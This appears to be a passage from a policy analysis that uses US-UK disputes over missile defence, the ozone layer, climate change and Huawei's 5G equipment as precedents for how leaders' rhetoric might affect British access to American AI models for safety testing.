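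Of the four cases, climate gives the most reason to doubt that Trump's posts about AI are harmless because little has happened since. His dismissal of climate change did limited harm to joint research while other people could protect it, and much more when they couldn't. But it is hard to separate the effect of his words from the effect of the interests behind them. A president who wanted to help the coal and oil industries might have cut the same programmes without calling climate change a "hoax". Calling it one probably made it easier for his officials to end scientific work that cost those industries nothing.

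### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

The Chinese company Huawei was one of the world's largest makers of equipment for mobile phone networks. American officials feared that China's government could use this equipment to spy on people or shut down a network, and they wanted allies to keep Huawei out of 5G, the new generation of networks. The US government was again the more alarmed of the two, while British officials said they could manage the risk.

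Britain was confident because it had unusual access to Huawei's products. Since 2010 Huawei had paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined them under the supervision of British intelligence. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, which British officials attributed to poor work rather than Chinese interference. They concluded that carelessly written software from any supplier was dangerous, and that a network should be able to keep working if one part failed or was compromised.

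The US government argued that inspection could never be enough, because a company can change its software afterwards. Even if Huawei's equipment had no hidden flaw today, China's government might one day order the company to do harm. Both the British and American arguments were reasonable, but the British one was about how well engineers could contain the damage, while the American one was about whether anyone should depend on a possible enemy at all.

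In May 2019 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, warned in London that insecure networks would make it harder for America to share information. In January 2020 American officials brought a new dossier to London and told reporters that using Huawei would be "madness". The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the Financial Times that he had no reason to think the intelligence relationship would suffer.

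On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed Huawei a limited role in the UK's 5G networks. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts, known as the core, and from sites near nuclear facilities and military bases. Elsewhere it capped Huawei's share at 35%. Trump was reportedly furious with Johnson in a phone call. A Republican senator had already proposed a law to stop the US sharing intelligence with countries that used Huawei's 5G equipment, but Congress did not pass it. Neither government announced any cut in intelligence sharing.

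The American warnings did have some effect inside Britain. In March, 38 Conservative MPs voted against their own government to ban Huawei by the end of 2022, cutting the government's majority to 24. It is unclear how many of them were responding to the warnings, because many had their own worries about China, which grew that spring with the pandemic and China's plans for a security law in Hong Kong.

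The decisive step came on 15 May 2020, when the US Commerce Department required chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. British inspectors had spent a decade learning how the old products worked, and much of that knowledge would no longer apply. On 14 July the British government banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that these measures and the January limits would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

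Officially, Britain banned Huawei because a US sanction had made a once manageable risk unmanageable, not because it had come round to the American view. But Trump told reporters that he had personally persuaded many countries not to use Huawei. A few days later, The Observer reported that British officials had privately told the company that the ban was partly a response to pressure from Trump. Both explanations could be true, since the sanction gave Johnson a good technical reason to do what the United States and many of his own MPs already wanted.

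A year of warnings and threats had not produced a ban. But the warnings had helped make Huawei unpopular in Parliament and left Johnson with few people to defend his original decision, which may have made the reversal quicker once the sanction came.

### How the cases compare

| Dispute | Who was more alarmed | What happened to cooperation | What mostly decided the outcome | What leaders' words did |
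|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 1983–1985 | London feared the shield, and Washington feared living without one | Britain joined the research within a year of Camp David | Shared interest in research, Britain's need for American weapons and intelligence, and no system ready to deploy | The four points hid the disagreement and gave Britain a promise to quote |
| Ozone layer, 1974–1990 | Washington at first, and London as well from 1988 | Both signed the Montreal Protocol and later strengthened it | Better evidence, tolerable costs and companies with replacements to sell | Thatcher's speeches came after Britain had signed, and may have helped to strengthen the treaty |
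| Climate change, from 2017 | London | Joint polar research grew, while American payments to international bodies stopped | Who controlled the money, and how far Congress and officials resisted Trump | "Hoax" did limited damage at first and may have made later cuts easier |
| Huawei, 2019–2020 | Washington | Intelligence sharing apparently continued, and Britain banned Huawei in the end | An American sanction on chips | Threats did not produce a ban, but probably weakened support for Huawei in Parliament |

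Public disagreement about danger did not, by itself, stop work that both governments valued in any of these disputes. The AI record of 2025 and 2026 is similar so far. Cooperation suffered only after someone had cut a budget, imposed a sanction or withdrawn from an institution. So a British official trying to predict AISI's access to American models would do better to watch the US Commerce Department than the president's posts.

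The Camp David points are the most useful precedent for Burnham. They let two leaders with opposite views of a technology approve the same research and postpone the decision about using it. A purely technical G20 text on AI could do the same for joint testing. But Thatcher could wait because the shield was decades away, whereas AI companies release new frontier models every few months. If an agreement postponed the hard decisions, the companies might make them first.

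Another difference is that private companies hold AI technology. SDI belonged to the American government, which could let Britain take part. The ozone case is closer, because governments depended on DuPont and ICI to invent replacements, and Falkner notes that they never seriously considered doing that research themselves. But scientists could measure the ozone layer without a chemical company's permission, whereas AISI needs permission from AI developers, who therefore control much of the evidence about the danger as well as the means of reducing it. Huawei also let British inspectors in, but it did so to win British customers, and Britain could refuse to buy. Britain has less leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, because it wants their models more than they need its market.

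The other difference is that the evidence of the gravest danger is still in dispute. People disagreed about the evidence in the earlier cases too, but some of those disagreements could be resolved. Satellites and aircraft could measure the ozone over Antarctica, and there was a definite answer to whether the Soviet radar broke the treaty. Reagan's economists could estimate deaths from skin cancer because doctors already knew a lot about the disease. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for human extinction by AI, and people who accept the same test results can still disagree about what a much more capable model would do.

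Weaker evidence could make leaders' words matter more for AI than they did for ozone. Reagan's economists had strong enough evidence to answer Hodel with numbers. When officials have less evidence to offer a dismissive president, his opinion may decide which research gets money. But weak evidence also makes it easier for each leader to ignore what the other says, so the effect on US-UK cooperation might still be small.

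Four chosen cases cannot prove a rule. They are well known partly because the quarrels were loud and the alliance survived them, so they may make it look stronger than it is. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a leader's language. Other cases could give a gloomier answer. In 1946, for example, Congress passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped build the atomic bomb. The two governments had not been arguing about how dangerous the bomb was, and they did not restore full cooperation until 1958.
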